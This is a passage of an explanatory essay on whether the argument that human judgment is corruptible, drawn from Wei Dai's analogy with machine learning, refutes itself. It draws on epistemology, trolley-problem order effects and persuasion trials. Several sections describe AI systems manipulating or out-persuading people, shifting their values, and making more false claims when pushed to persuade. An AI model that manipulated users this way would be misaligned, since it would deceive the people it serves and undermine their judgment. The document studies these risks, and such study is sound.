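# Does the argument that human values and reasoning are corruptible defeat itself?

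## The claim that human judgment can be corrupted, and the reply that it defeats itself

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want or value. Most proposals in the field rely heavily on human judgment. People rate a system's answers, approve or reject its plans, and make the choices from which it learns what is good. Some writers on alignment doubt that human judgment is fit for this role. They argue that novel situations, clever arguments or skilled persuasion can corrupt a person's values or reasoning, so that she judges worse than before and may not notice. They conclude that nobody should fully trust human judgment under these influences. This report calls their reasoning the corruptibility argument.

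The self-defeat reply to the corruptibility argument is that humans came up with the argument and humans judge whether its premises are convincing. If human judgment is untrustworthy, then the judgment behind the argument seems untrustworthy too, and an argument that nobody has reason to believe gives nobody reason to distrust anything. The same pattern appears in much older debates over skepticism, the position that people have far less knowledge or justified belief than they suppose, and perhaps none. A standard complaint against the skeptic is that she uses reasoning to conclude that reasoning is worthless.

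The answer matters for how people build AI systems. If the reply works, the corruption argument gives alignment researchers no reason to stop treating considered human approval as the final test of a system's behaviour. If it fails, they have to work out which human judgments should serve as that test and under what conditions.

### Dai's argument from machine learning

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on cryptography and had long written about AI safety and decision theory, stated the argument concisely. He began with two weaknesses of machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Such systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Faint changes to the pixels of a photograph can make an image classifier label it a sheep, though people can still see plainly what it shows.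 The systems also perform badly under distributional shift, a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it receives later. A program that learned to recognize pedestrians from daytime pictures may miss them at night, even if nobody is trying to fool it.

Dai then applied this to people. A human being, on his description, is at least partly a collection of modules much like machine-learning systems, and the process that "designed" them had little foresight. Engineers expect systems of that kind to misbehave on strange inputs, and Dai could see no reason to expect better of the parts of the mind that assign value to things. With one step added that he left unspoken, the argument runs like this:

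- (a) Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike those they learned from.
- (b) Human minds resemble such systems in the respects that produce these failures.
- (c) So human values and reasoning probably fail on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs too.
- (d) Nobody should fully trust a judgment on inputs where it probably fails.
- (e) So nobody should fully trust human judgment on such inputs.

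The unstated step is (d). It is easy to overlook because it sounds like common sense, but it is a principle about what people ought to believe, and the argument depends on it as much as on the facts about machines. Dai's practical conclusion was that designers of AI should not start by assuming that humans are safe.

This is an argument from analogy, so it can be no stronger than the likeness in (b). Dai presented the likeness as the default expectation, which leaves the burden of proof with anyone who thinks that human minds are different. One alignment researcher argued that they are different because people can reason explicitly and often know the limits of what they know, so they ought to be able to tell when an input is tricking them. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that a clash between them produces a useful feeling of confusion. But both can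 err in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward what she already wants to believe, and Dai doubted that the check would hold against a really powerful effort to get past it.

Some direct evidence supports (b), though it concerns eyesight. Google DeepMind (2024) described experiments in which volunteers looked at pairs of altered images and answered questions such as which was more sheep-like. More than half the time, they chose the image that the researchers had altered in that direction. The effect was weaker on people than on machines, and it does not show that human values can be corrupted in the same way. It does count against the idea that human perception is immune to this kind of attack.

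Dai illustrates his worry about values with an example of an unfamiliar input. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she shut it down? Does it help if she saves the game first, even if she never plans to resume it? What if another copy with identical creatures is running on the same machine? Our intuitions about life and death formed in a narrow range of circumstances, none like this one. Caution doesn't settle the matter either, because if the creatures have no moral claim on her, keeping the game running indefinitely uses up resources that could have done some good elsewhere.

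Dai thought that advanced AI would produce such cases much faster than moral thinking could keep up. It might quickly hand people great power, or offer pleasures that parts of their motivation cannot resist, like a stronger form of social media addiction. It might also corrupt people while trying to help them. An AI trying to find out what its user likes best might propose options, keep the ones she rates highly, vary them and propose again. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier does much the same, keeping whichever alterations move the output in the desired direction. If there are options the user would mistakenly rate very highly, a thorough search will tend to find them. And if she asks the AI for moral or philosophical arguments, it may sincerely produce some that are wrong and extremely persuasive.

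Dai described deliberate corruption as a separate problem, one in which he thought the attacker had an advantage. An AI that sets out to change someone's values can easily test its success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values or started to act as the AI's owner wants. A protecting AI has no comparable test, because it would need a way to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify one. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would protect her but stop her moral development. Dai has continued to discuss the subject, and Forethought, a research organisation, lists AI superpersuasion, meaning persuasion well beyond human ability, among the topics of its 2026 interview with him.

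### How much of human judgment is under suspicion

Someone who calls human judgment corruptible may mean at least three things, and the self-defeat reply has a different chance against each.

The weakest version of the claim is an *existence claim*, that human judgment goes wrong on some inputs. Hardly anybody denies it. An alignment researcher discussing Dai's argument said as much, then asked what the analogy with machine learning added. The question is fair, because everyone knew without studying image classifiers that people make mistakes, fall for cults and vote for demagogues.

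Dai answered that the analogy had moved him to a stronger view. He had previously thought of human failures as like software bugs, which show up in rare edge cases. He now thought that people behave sensibly only in a "small, hard to define region" of the space of inputs, with a great deal of bad behaviour all around it. This is the *region claim*. Because the region is small, an input that nobody has chosen for its familiarity will probably fall outside it. Because the region is hard to define, a person cannot check an input against a known boundary. A programmer who believes that a program has a few bugs will use it and fix them as they appear, but one who believes that it runs correctly only under conditions nobody has managed to specify will want a positive reason to rely on it each time.

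Dai does not hold the strongest version, the *global claim* that no human judgment deserves trust on any input, and several of his proposals would make no sense if he did. He counted moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms that people already have. He thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually converge on correct judgments if people had enough time and friendly company to discuss things with. He also suggested building an AI that ultimately answers to idealized humans, such as simulated people in a familiar, supportive environment where no powerful agent can manipulate them. Someone who distrusted all human judgment would gain nothing by consulting humans, even idealized ones.

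Dai did not exempt reasoning from suspicion either. He said that explicit reasoning can be wrong very often in the short and even the medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever converge on the truth. He expected reasoning to have its own adversarial examples, arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. (Whether reflection or gut instinct is the better safeguard is disputed, and one of his readers favored instinct.) His position is therefore a form of what can be called partial corruptibility, the claim that human judgment is unreliable only for some inputs, subjects, times or persons. His suspicion of reasoning is the most important detail of his view for the self-defeat reply, because it means that some abstract arguments are unreliable, and the corruptibility argument is itself abstract.

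The reply has little force against the existence claim, because the fact that some inputs mislead people is no reason to suspect one particular inference about machine learning. It applies directly to the global claim, since any reasoning that leads to that claim is itself human judgment. Against the region claim, its success depends on whether the corruptibility argument itself falls inside the region where human judgment is safe. The argument starts from mundane engineering results that many people have reproduced. Its later steps compare two very different kinds of mind and draw a conclusion about how much to trust values in general, and neither evolution nor ordinary schooling gave anyone much practice at that. If the safe region is as small as Dai thinks, one could reasonably doubt that the argument lies inside it.

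Both sides may be tempted to switch claims mid-argument. A critic can refute the global claim and then conclude that the worry about corruption is incoherent. A defender under pressure can retreat to the existence claim, which is easy to defend because it has so little content. The region claim is the one worth arguing about. If it is true, people should distrust their judgments much more than they usually do, but they can still rely on some of them.

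### Defeaters and evidence about oneself

To state the reply exactly, we need a few terms from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. A *defeater* is something a person learns that removes her justification for a belief. Suppose she believes a café is open because a website lists its hours. If she walks past and sees the lights off and the chairs on the tables, she has a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the belief is false. If she learns instead that nobody has updated the website for three years, she has an *undercutting defeater*. The café may well be open, but she has lost her reason for thinking so and should have no opinion until she finds out.

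If the corruptibility argument works, it supplies an undercutting defeater, which means it undermines our reasons for a moral conviction without showing that the conviction is false. Machuca's *Global Evolutionary Arguments* describes a related argument as an undercutting defeater for the belief that human belief-forming processes as a whole are reliable. That argument is meant to lead to agnosticism, since we could not rule out that most of our beliefs are true or that most are false.

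The undercutting here comes from higher-order evidence. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a belief is true, from higher-order evidence, which is about ourselves and our ability to judge the evidence we have. When a nurse works out a dose, the patient's weight and the label on the bottle are first-order evidence. The fact that she has been awake for thirty hours is higher-order evidence. It doesn't affect how many milligrams the patient needs, but it is an excellent reason to have someone check her calculation. Koon uses the name calibrationism for the view that higher-order evidence can take away a belief's justification. On this view, a person with good reason to think one of her ways of forming beliefs is unreliable is no longer justified in keeping the beliefs it produced. Dai's premises are higher-order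 evidence about how our whole species judges, and someone could accept all of them without learning anything about whether it is wrong to switch off the game.

The *independence requirement* says that when a person has reason to suspect one of her faculties, she must set aside what it reports and use her remaining evidence to estimate how reliable she is. In Koon's example, someone who discovers that a drug has impaired her ability to think about mathematics should set aside her mathematical intuitions when she decides how to respond. She may still rely on what she knows about pharmacology and psychology, because the news about the drug gave her no reason to doubt her judgment there. The requirement is meant to rule out defences like that of Koon's astrologer, who hears that there is no conceivable mechanism by which the stars could influence human affairs and replies that her horoscopes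 are reliable because she has seen it written in the stars. Not every epistemologist accepts the requirement, and most discussion of it has concerned a different problem, how to respond when someone equally competent disagrees with you.

Under this rule, a person cannot answer Dai by consulting her values and reporting that they seem to be in good order, because corrupted values could seem that way to her too. But the more of her judgment is under suspicion, the more the rule tells her to set aside. The mathematician on the drug has plenty left to reason with. If all human judgment is under suspicion, nothing is left, so she has no evidence that people are reliable and no trustworthy way to work out that they are not. A critic can use this to press the self-defeat reply.

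### Formal and epistemic self-refutation

Machuca points out that philosophers do not agree on what it is for an argument to refute itself. He uses Richard Fumerton's 1995 account, which separates two charges that people often treat as one.

An argument is *formally* self-refuting when its conclusion is inconsistent with its premises, or when the conclusion would have to be false in order to make sense. A crude example is the argument that there are no truths because astronomers have established the truth that the Earth goes round the Sun, while earlier astronomers believed the opposite. If the first premise is correct, there is at least one truth, so the conclusion must be false. We can see this without knowing who made the argument or how they came to believe its premises.

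An argument is *epistemically* self-refuting when, if its conclusion were true, nobody would be justified in accepting its premises. A man who reads in his newspaper that newspapers get most things wrong might conclude that no newspaper report is a good reason to believe anything. The report and his conclusion could both be true, but if his conclusion is true, he isn't justified in believing that newspapers get most things wrong, because a newspaper report was his only reason to believe it. Machuca's example is the argument against the reliability of human belief-forming processes as a whole. Natural selection shaped those processes; selection favours survival and reproduction; false beliefs can serve survival and reproduction as well as true ones; so the belief that the processes are reliable is unjustified. Anyone who accepts this argument has used those processes to learn the theory of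 evolution and to follow the inference. If the conclusion is true, she isn't justified in relying on the theory or the inference.

The philosopher Bardon draws a similar distinction between self-falsifying and self-stultifying propositions, and complains that people who accuse skeptics of defeating themselves have mostly failed to distinguish the two.

The complaint has force here too, because the corruptibility argument is not formally self-refuting. "Image classifiers fail on altered photographs" and "human values fail outside a small region" can both be true. Even the global claim does not contradict the engineering results it starts from. The argument can be self-refuting only epistemically, and only if its conclusion applies to the judgment on which its premises rest. An argument with this defect may still have true premises, valid reasoning and a true conclusion. Showing that the corruptibility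 argument is epistemically self-refuting would therefore show that people are not entitled to believe it on these grounds, but not that their judgment is sound.

### The reply in numbered steps

The self-defeat reply has a well-developed model in the dispute over debunking arguments, which are arguments that a belief is unjustified because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Evolutionary debunkers of morality argue that natural selection gave our ancestors moral instincts chiefly because these helped them cooperate. If there are moral facts that do not depend on human minds, they say, instincts selected for cooperation would track those facts only by a remarkable coincidence, so our moral beliefs are unjustified. Several philosophers, among them Katia Vavova, Selim Berker, and Arnon and Yair Levy, have objected that this argument also undermines itself, because it relies on principles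 about what one ought to believe, and evolution shaped our instincts about those as well.

Koon sets this objection out as a reductio ad absurdum, a proof that supposes a claim and derives its contradictory. With corruption in place of evolution it becomes:

1. Suppose that the corruptibility argument gives us good reason to distrust human judgment.
2. If it does, it gives us equally good reason to distrust the judgment that people use in making and assessing the corruptibility argument. (*Scope premise*)
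3. If we have good reason to distrust that judgment, we should not accept the argument's premises.
4. If we should not accept its premises, the argument gives us no reason to distrust human judgment. (*Restoration premise*)
5. So the argument gives us no reason to distrust human judgment, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Therefore the corruptibility argument gives us no good reason to distrust human judgment.

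The self-defeat argument is valid. Steps 2 to 4 lead from the supposition to its own denial, and a claim that would be false if it were true cannot be true. A defender of the corruptibility argument therefore has to reject one of those steps.

The scope premise depends on the word "equally". In Koon's version, the corresponding step goes from moral beliefs to beliefs about evidence, and the objector has to show that evolution gives as much reason to doubt the second as the first. In the alignment version, the step goes from the inputs Dai describes to Dai's own thinking. The critic can support this step with Dai's own claims. Dai expects that there are extremely persuasive wrong arguments, his own argument persuaded him, and he cannot tell from the feeling of being persuaded whether an argument is good or one of those. The defender can answer that doubting some inputs does not mean doubting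 all of them. An input is adversarial because someone searched for whatever would convince its audience, and nobody built the argument from machine learning that way. This answer works better for adversarial inputs than for unfamiliar ones, though, because a subject can be unfamiliar without anyone having designed it to mislead.

Step 3 seems uncontroversial and gets the least attention. It relies on the principle that one should not accept what rests only on a judgment one has good reason to distrust, which is nearly the same as step (d) of the corruptibility argument. The critic may use her opponent's own rule against him, since a reductio can assume whatever the opponent is committed to. But she cannot then treat the rule as discredited while still relying on it to discredit him, and it is not obvious that she can avoid this.

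The restoration premise is the step from "we should not accept the argument" to "we have no reason for distrust". For many arguments that step is harmless. If a witness turns out to have invented his story about the butler, the household can go back to trusting the butler. But if the household dismisses the story because nobody there, including the butler, can be relied on to tell the truth, the dismissal gives them no reason to trust him. Koon, who rejects the self-defeat objection to evolutionary debunking, thinks that it fails at this step, and that a person who cannot trust her principles about evidence has more reason to suspend her moral beliefs, not less. The critic needs both the restoration premise and the scope premise, which are independent, so the corruptibility argument survives the objection if either is false.

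Koon also considers a version of the reply aimed at the person making the argument, a *tu quoque* ("you too"). It charges the debunker with inconsistency because she asserts the conclusion while believing premises that the conclusion would forbid her to believe. Applied to Dai, the charge would be that he cannot sincerely distrust human reasoning while recommending a piece of it. This version is easier to defend because it needs no restoration premise, but it achieves less. If Dai is inconsistent, he has to give something up, but the charge does not establish what. He could become consistent by trusting his argument somewhat less and his values much less.

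Nobody in the 2018 discussion put the numbered reply to Dai, and the version above is a reconstruction from the debunking literature. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* also applies evolutionary debunking arguments to the problem of aligning AI systems with an appropriate set of values. But one can discuss what debunking means for alignment without accusing anybody of self-defeat, so not every appearance of debunking in this field is an instance of the reply.

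### How a value could be wrong by its own standard

One of Dai's readers raised a deep objection that is easy to confuse with the self-defeat reply. When an image classifier calls a photograph of a cat a sheep, it is mistaken because the photograph shows a cat. It is less clear what the corresponding mistake would be for a person's values. The reader argued that a value system cannot disagree with itself and that, for the purposes of alignment, it is the standard everything else has to meet. He allowed that a person's values might be inconsistent or might change. But he expected to be indifferent between two situations completely alien to him, and he did not see what could make even a random ranking of them incorrect if that was the ranking his values gave.

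The reader's objection concerns what corruption is, whereas the self-defeat reply concerns who can detect it. If the reader is right, values cannot be corrupted, because judgment can get worse only relative to a standard, and values would have none. The corruptibility argument would then fail at (c), for values, whoever made it. A perfectly reliable observer from another planet could raise the same objection but not the self-defeat reply, since her reasoning would not involve human judgment. The objection also does not extend to beliefs about matters of fact, where the facts set a standard that no one's preferences can alter. The self-defeat reply applies to factual reasoning as much as to values, as the scope premise requires.

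One of Dai's two responses appeals to degrees of arbitrariness. We already treat a value that someone learned as a child in familiar surroundings, or one with a deep philosophical justification, as less arbitrary than one she acquired when a cosmic ray struck her brain. A verdict that her mind produces more or less at random, in a situation it was never fitted for, seems to him closer to the cosmic ray case. He said we can use philosophical reasoning to decide such cases, for example by asking whether there is a right way to extend the parts of our values that make more sense to the parts that make less.

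His other response needs no standard outside the person. He suggested that our values apply to our mental models of the physical world rather than directly to the world itself, and that these models can be wrong. He mentioned ineffective charities, many of which may work like adversarial examples against the part of the brain that estimates how much we are helping. A donor who gives to one of them wants to help people, and she has failed by her own standard. Her values are intact, but the part of her brain that judges what would satisfy them has been deceived.

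The second response meets the reader's objection in many cases, probably including most of the addictions and frauds that people worry about. The first response is more vulnerable. It uses philosophical reasoning to decide which values are in good order, but Dai also expects persuasive mistakes to mislead philosophical reasoning. His account of what corruption is therefore leads back to the question of who can be trusted to find it, and the self-defeat reply does apply to that question.

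Another of his readers came closer to the reply by posing a dilemma. The reader argued that if we can never identify the situations in which our values go wrong, the problem can't be solved, because a solution would have to identify them, and that if we can identify them, our complete values were never really vulnerable. This dilemma is about whether the problem has a remedy, and the reader did not ask how, in the first case, anyone could have found out that the problem exists. It also overlooks that people often recognize a corrupted judgment, their own or somebody else's, only after it has done its damage.

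## Evidence of corruption and the abilities needed to recognize it

The scope premise extends distrust of human judgment in general to the judgment behind the corruptibility argument. This step is less plausible because judging involves many abilities, such as counting, comparing, generalizing and deciding what is good, and a person can be bad at one and fine at another. A carpenter who misjudges lengths by eye can still discover his error by reading a tape measure. Dai is mainly suspicious of the abilities people use to assign value, but also of explicit reasoning when people face very persuasive arguments or unfamiliar subjects. Whether his argument undermines itself depends on how much the evidence for it relies on those same abilities.

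### Verdicts that change with the order of the questions

Experiments on moral puzzles provide the evidence of corruption that takes the least moral judgment to recognize. In one pair of these puzzles, a runaway boxcar is heading toward five people. In Switch, someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can save them only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read cases like these affects how they judge them, and that professional philosophers are as susceptible to this effect as anyone else.

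In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and had them rate cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before they saw the question. These participants spent about twice as long on the cases as the others.

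People who read Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while people who read it after a case like Push gave it 4.2. When Switch came first, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally bad, compared with 45% when Switch came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. The effect was no smaller among people told to reflect, or among philosophers who already knew the puzzle, claimed expertise in it or said their opinion about it was stable. Professors who specialized in ethics seemed to shift more than other philosophers, though that difference could have been due to chance. The result surprised Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Cushman, a psychologist, who ran the study. They were still inclined to think that a high enough level of expertise would protect somebody, but they had found no evidence of it. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily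 Nous, later studies have confirmed the finding.

The same participants also had to choose between two responses to a disaster. One would save a quarter of the potential victims for certain, and the other offered a one in four chance of saving them all. (Some participants read a version with thirds instead of quarters.) Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the questionnaire described the outcomes as deaths, and 32% did when it described them as lives saved.

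We can see that something has gone wrong here without solving the trolley problem. The researchers set the order at random, and with more than three hundred people in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 21 points. So at least about 21% of respondents would have compared the two cases differently if they had read them in the other order. The verdicts such a person would give in the two orders can't both be right. If Push and Switch are equally bad, she makes a mistake when Switch comes first, and if they are not, she makes one when it comes second.

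This inference requires one judgment about reasons, that the order of two questions has no bearing on how bad it is to kill somebody. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed this, but acknowledged that there might still be some way to see the effects as rational. One proposal about the disaster cases is that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better than it is. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this because experts who know the intended meaning should then have shown a smaller effect, and they did not. In the trolley cases, reading Push first might alert people to something they would otherwise overlook in Switch, but then the people who read Switch first made a mistake by overlooking it. The judgment that order is irrelevant assumes very little and concerns nothing strange or new, so Dai's suspicion does not naturally apply to it.

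Each participant saw the cases in only one order, so none of them could have discovered the effect by examining their own answers. Discovering it required comparing groups of participants, which is a different ability from moral insight or self-knowledge.

The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether the effect spreads from cases to principles. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2015 study, the order made no detectable difference to endorsement of the doctrine. But philosophers' answers about another principle, on whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming him at a distance, did depend on whether they had read Push or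 a version in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. This matters for the self-defeat reply because step (d) of the corruptibility argument, that nobody should fully trust a judgment where it probably fails, is also an abstract principle. If philosophers' principles are as unstable as their verdicts on cases, (d) is a little less secure than it looks.

### What the persuasion trials measured

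Trials of persuasion by AI are closer to what Dai fears, since he worries about systems that search for whatever will convince their audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, which involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation.

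The conversations moved people by 9.4 points in the average condition. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

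Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and the chance to win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people another 4.6 points. Some debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, partly by practising against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to writing about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

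When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. Other research gives less cause for concern. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot did no better than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue that the popular view that trivial stimuli barely connected to politics can sway voters lacks empirical support. Their argument is compatible with the persuasion results, because a fourteen-minute conversation full of claims is not a trivial stimulus. It is still relevant to the scope premise, because it shows that the ordinary methods of social science can produce evidence against a supposed flaw in human judgment as well as evidence for one.

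To carry out such trials, researchers have to assign people to groups at random, record numbers and calculate averages and margins of error. They do not have to know whether the policies are wise. The trials also do not depend on anyone's intuitions about probability, which matters because a critic could object that people are bad at this kind of reasoning too. People often judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman, reviewing earlier work, report that education does fairly little to cure errors of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues published their main plans for analysis before collecting the data, ran the calculations in standard software, and released enough data and code for others, including those who dislike the results, to repeat the calculations. People invented such procedures because they knew their intuitions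 were unreliable.

There is also some evidence that mathematical skill and steadiness in moral verdicts are separate abilities. In earlier research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, philosophers did better than others on short mathematical problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Yet a different sample of philosophers gave verdicts on Switch that were no steadier than anyone else's. The comparison is rough because the samples differed. The scope premise requires doubts about one ability to apply just as strongly to the other.

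### Being moved and being corrupted

A ten-point shift on a rating scale shows that a conversation changed people's views. Corruption also requires that the conversation made their judgment worse, which the scale does not measure. People often change their minds about policy because they have learned something.

Beliefs about matters of fact can be checked against an outside standard. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for 466,769 claims that the chatbots made in the 2025 trials. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those that professional fact-checkers gave a sample of them (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell in several of the conditions where persuasion rose. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from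 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it dropped from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. In the settings that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

This doesn't mean that lying itself persuades people. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion, and the false ones seem to have been a by-product. In the 2026 experiments, too, the total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and true and false claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and participants' sense that the partner had lied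 or made things up.

Here the trials do cast doubt on an ability that the argument also relies on, since researchers have to tell true claims from false ones. But participants in these conversations faced dozens of claims from someone who wanted them to agree, while the fact-checkers had time and sources, and nobody was trying to persuade them. That people miss falsehoods in such conversations is weak evidence that they miss them when fact-checking.

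A participant who changes her mind about a tax after such a conversation may not have been corrupted. She may have learned more truths than falsehoods, and Hackenburg and colleagues allow that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed. But if false claims would have moved her about as far as true ones, her change of mind is little evidence about the merits of the tax. She then has an undercutting defeater for her new opinion, though the opinion may still be correct.

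Election trials allow a slightly stronger conclusion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each side's chatbot moved people toward its candidate by two or three points on a scale of 100, even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Suppose a voter would otherwise put her support for Harris at 40. A chatbot for Harris takes her to about 43, and a chatbot for Trump takes her to about 37. If there is a right number, at least one of these conversations moves her further from it. She could have been rational in both cases, because the chatbots gave her different information and it is reasonable to lean toward the only side one has heard. In that respect the result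 is weaker than the order effect, where everybody saw the same two cases.

The condition "if there is a right number" matters because how much support a candidate deserves depends on what is worth having in a society, which no one can simply look up. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. These figures measure how much people's giving changed. Whether the AI improved people, corrupted them or did neither is a moral question, and most people would answer it differently if the money had gone to a fraudster.

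There are several standards for judging whether a person's values have been corrupted, but each has a problem. We could compare them with her earlier values, but then all moral growth would count as corruption. We could ask whether she later approves of the change, but thorough corruption would make her approve. We could also ask what she would endorse after careful reflection in good conditions. This is by far the most attractive standard, but it relies on the ability to reflect, which Dai has claimed sometimes goes wrong for long stretches.

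### Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories

Dai once offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible examples of one group of people exploiting the weaknesses of another's minds. Conspiracy theories are the easiest of these to recognize, because most of them make false factual claims. Nazism also spread many falsehoods, but describing it only as a large error about biology and economics leaves out most of what was wrong with it. Calling it a corruption of values requires judging that its values were worse than those they replaced. Committed Nazis thought its values were better, and they had their own account of who had corrupted whom.

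Skilled persuasion also turned people against slavery. Abolitionists used pamphlets, speeches and shocking images to change what people cared about, and a slaveholder could well have complained that they were playing on his neighbours' weaknesses. The two campaigns look alike in important ways if we describe only the psychological process. They differ because one made people's values better and the other made them worse, and we know this by moral judgment.

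These examples rely on moral judgment, one of the abilities the argument calls into question. This helps the self-defeat reply less than it might seem, because under the region claim moral judgment is not suspect on every subject, and if it is reliable anywhere, it is reliable on whether mass murder is wrong. A harder problem for the argument is that we can only cite corruption we already recognize. If a corruption succeeded so completely that everyone who inherited it approved of it, nobody would list it as an example.

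### The case against reflection

People who want to know whether a change in their values was for the better usually think it over. Several philosophers have used psychology to argue that this kind of reflection is worth less than it seems. The most prominent is Hilary Kornblith. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) summarizes his 2012 critique and responds to it. Kornblith draws on experiments such as one from 1977 in which people compared stockings laid out in a row. They chose the stockings at the right end four times as often as those at the left, but when asked for their reasons, they mentioned the knit, the weave and the workmanship. In Kornblith's view, people are often unaware of what influences their beliefs, and their sincere explanations are often inventions. If reflection is reliable only when people can identify their actual reasons, then it is not reliable.

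Ambardekar accepts the psychological claims but denies that reflection requires this kind of self-knowledge. A juror who asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict is reflecting, and she can do it well without knowing what first made her suspect the defendant. The corruptibility argument mostly involves this kind of reflection. One can ask whether facts about image classifiers support a conclusion about people without knowing why Dai was drawn to the idea.

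Kornblith also argues that reflection has to change people's minds for the better, and that the evidence suggests it does not. Ambardekar accepts the requirement. He takes no side on whether people who think alone meet it, but he argues that Kornblith's evidence does not extend to people who exchange reasons and objections. He thinks there is some ground for optimism about this social reflection, though he does not claim to have proved it reliable. The experiments with trolley cases fit his distinction, since they tested people reflecting alone, typically for a minute or two. Dai's argument, in contrast, has had readers who could object to it. How much that protects it is uncertain, because a wrong but very persuasive argument might persuade a whole discussion group.

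A general attack on reflection would satisfy the scope premise better than anything else in this literature. Someone who infers from the stocking experiment that reflection has little value has reasoned about what her evidence supports, which counts as reflection under Ambardekar's definition. Her conclusion might therefore undermine her own inference, though it would not undermine the count of stockings.

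### The analogy with machine learning

None of the experiments establishes Dai's region claim, that people judge sensibly only within a small part of the range of possible inputs. The trials tested short conversations about ordinary policies, and the trolley studies tested a few puzzles. Some verdicts in the trolley studies changed little with the order of the cases. For example, the average rating of Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Dai's claim also covers inputs that nobody has tried, and Dai generalizes to those mainly by analogy between minds and machine-learning systems.

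Generalizing from known cases has worked very well where people can test their conclusions and correct mistakes. One alignment researcher pointed out to Dai that explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which it evolved. Engineers found that image classifiers are fragile by testing them on altered pictures, and anyone who doubts this can repeat the test. But the inference from classifiers to human values has not been tested and corrected in this way, and it concerns the kind of unfamiliar situation in which Dai himself expects people to reason badly.

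| Support for the corruptibility argument | What a person has to be able to do | Does Dai's argument accuse that ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Order effects | Compare groups; see that the order of questions doesn't alter the morality of a case | Hardly at all |
| Shifts of opinion in persuasion trials | Assign at random, count, calculate | No |
| False claims by persuasive AI | Check facts with time and sources | Only under pressure or in haste |
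| Nazism and cults | Tell better values from worse | Yes, but least in extreme cases |
| Likeness of minds to machine-learning systems | Generalize from known systems to a very different one | Yes, to an uncertain degree |

The scope premise is false for the first three kinds of support in the table, so a defender could avoid the reply by relying only on those. She could still say that irrelevant details change people's verdicts on hard moral cases, and that people often fail to notice when a persuasive partner is telling them falsehoods. Those claims would be a good reason not to treat a user's approval at the end of a long conversation with an AI as proof that the AI served the user well. They would not support the broader claim that human values fail nearly everywhere outside familiar situations. For that, the defender needs the analogy, and there the critic's doubt about her reasoning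 is fair.

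## Debunking arguments and whether they undermine their own premises

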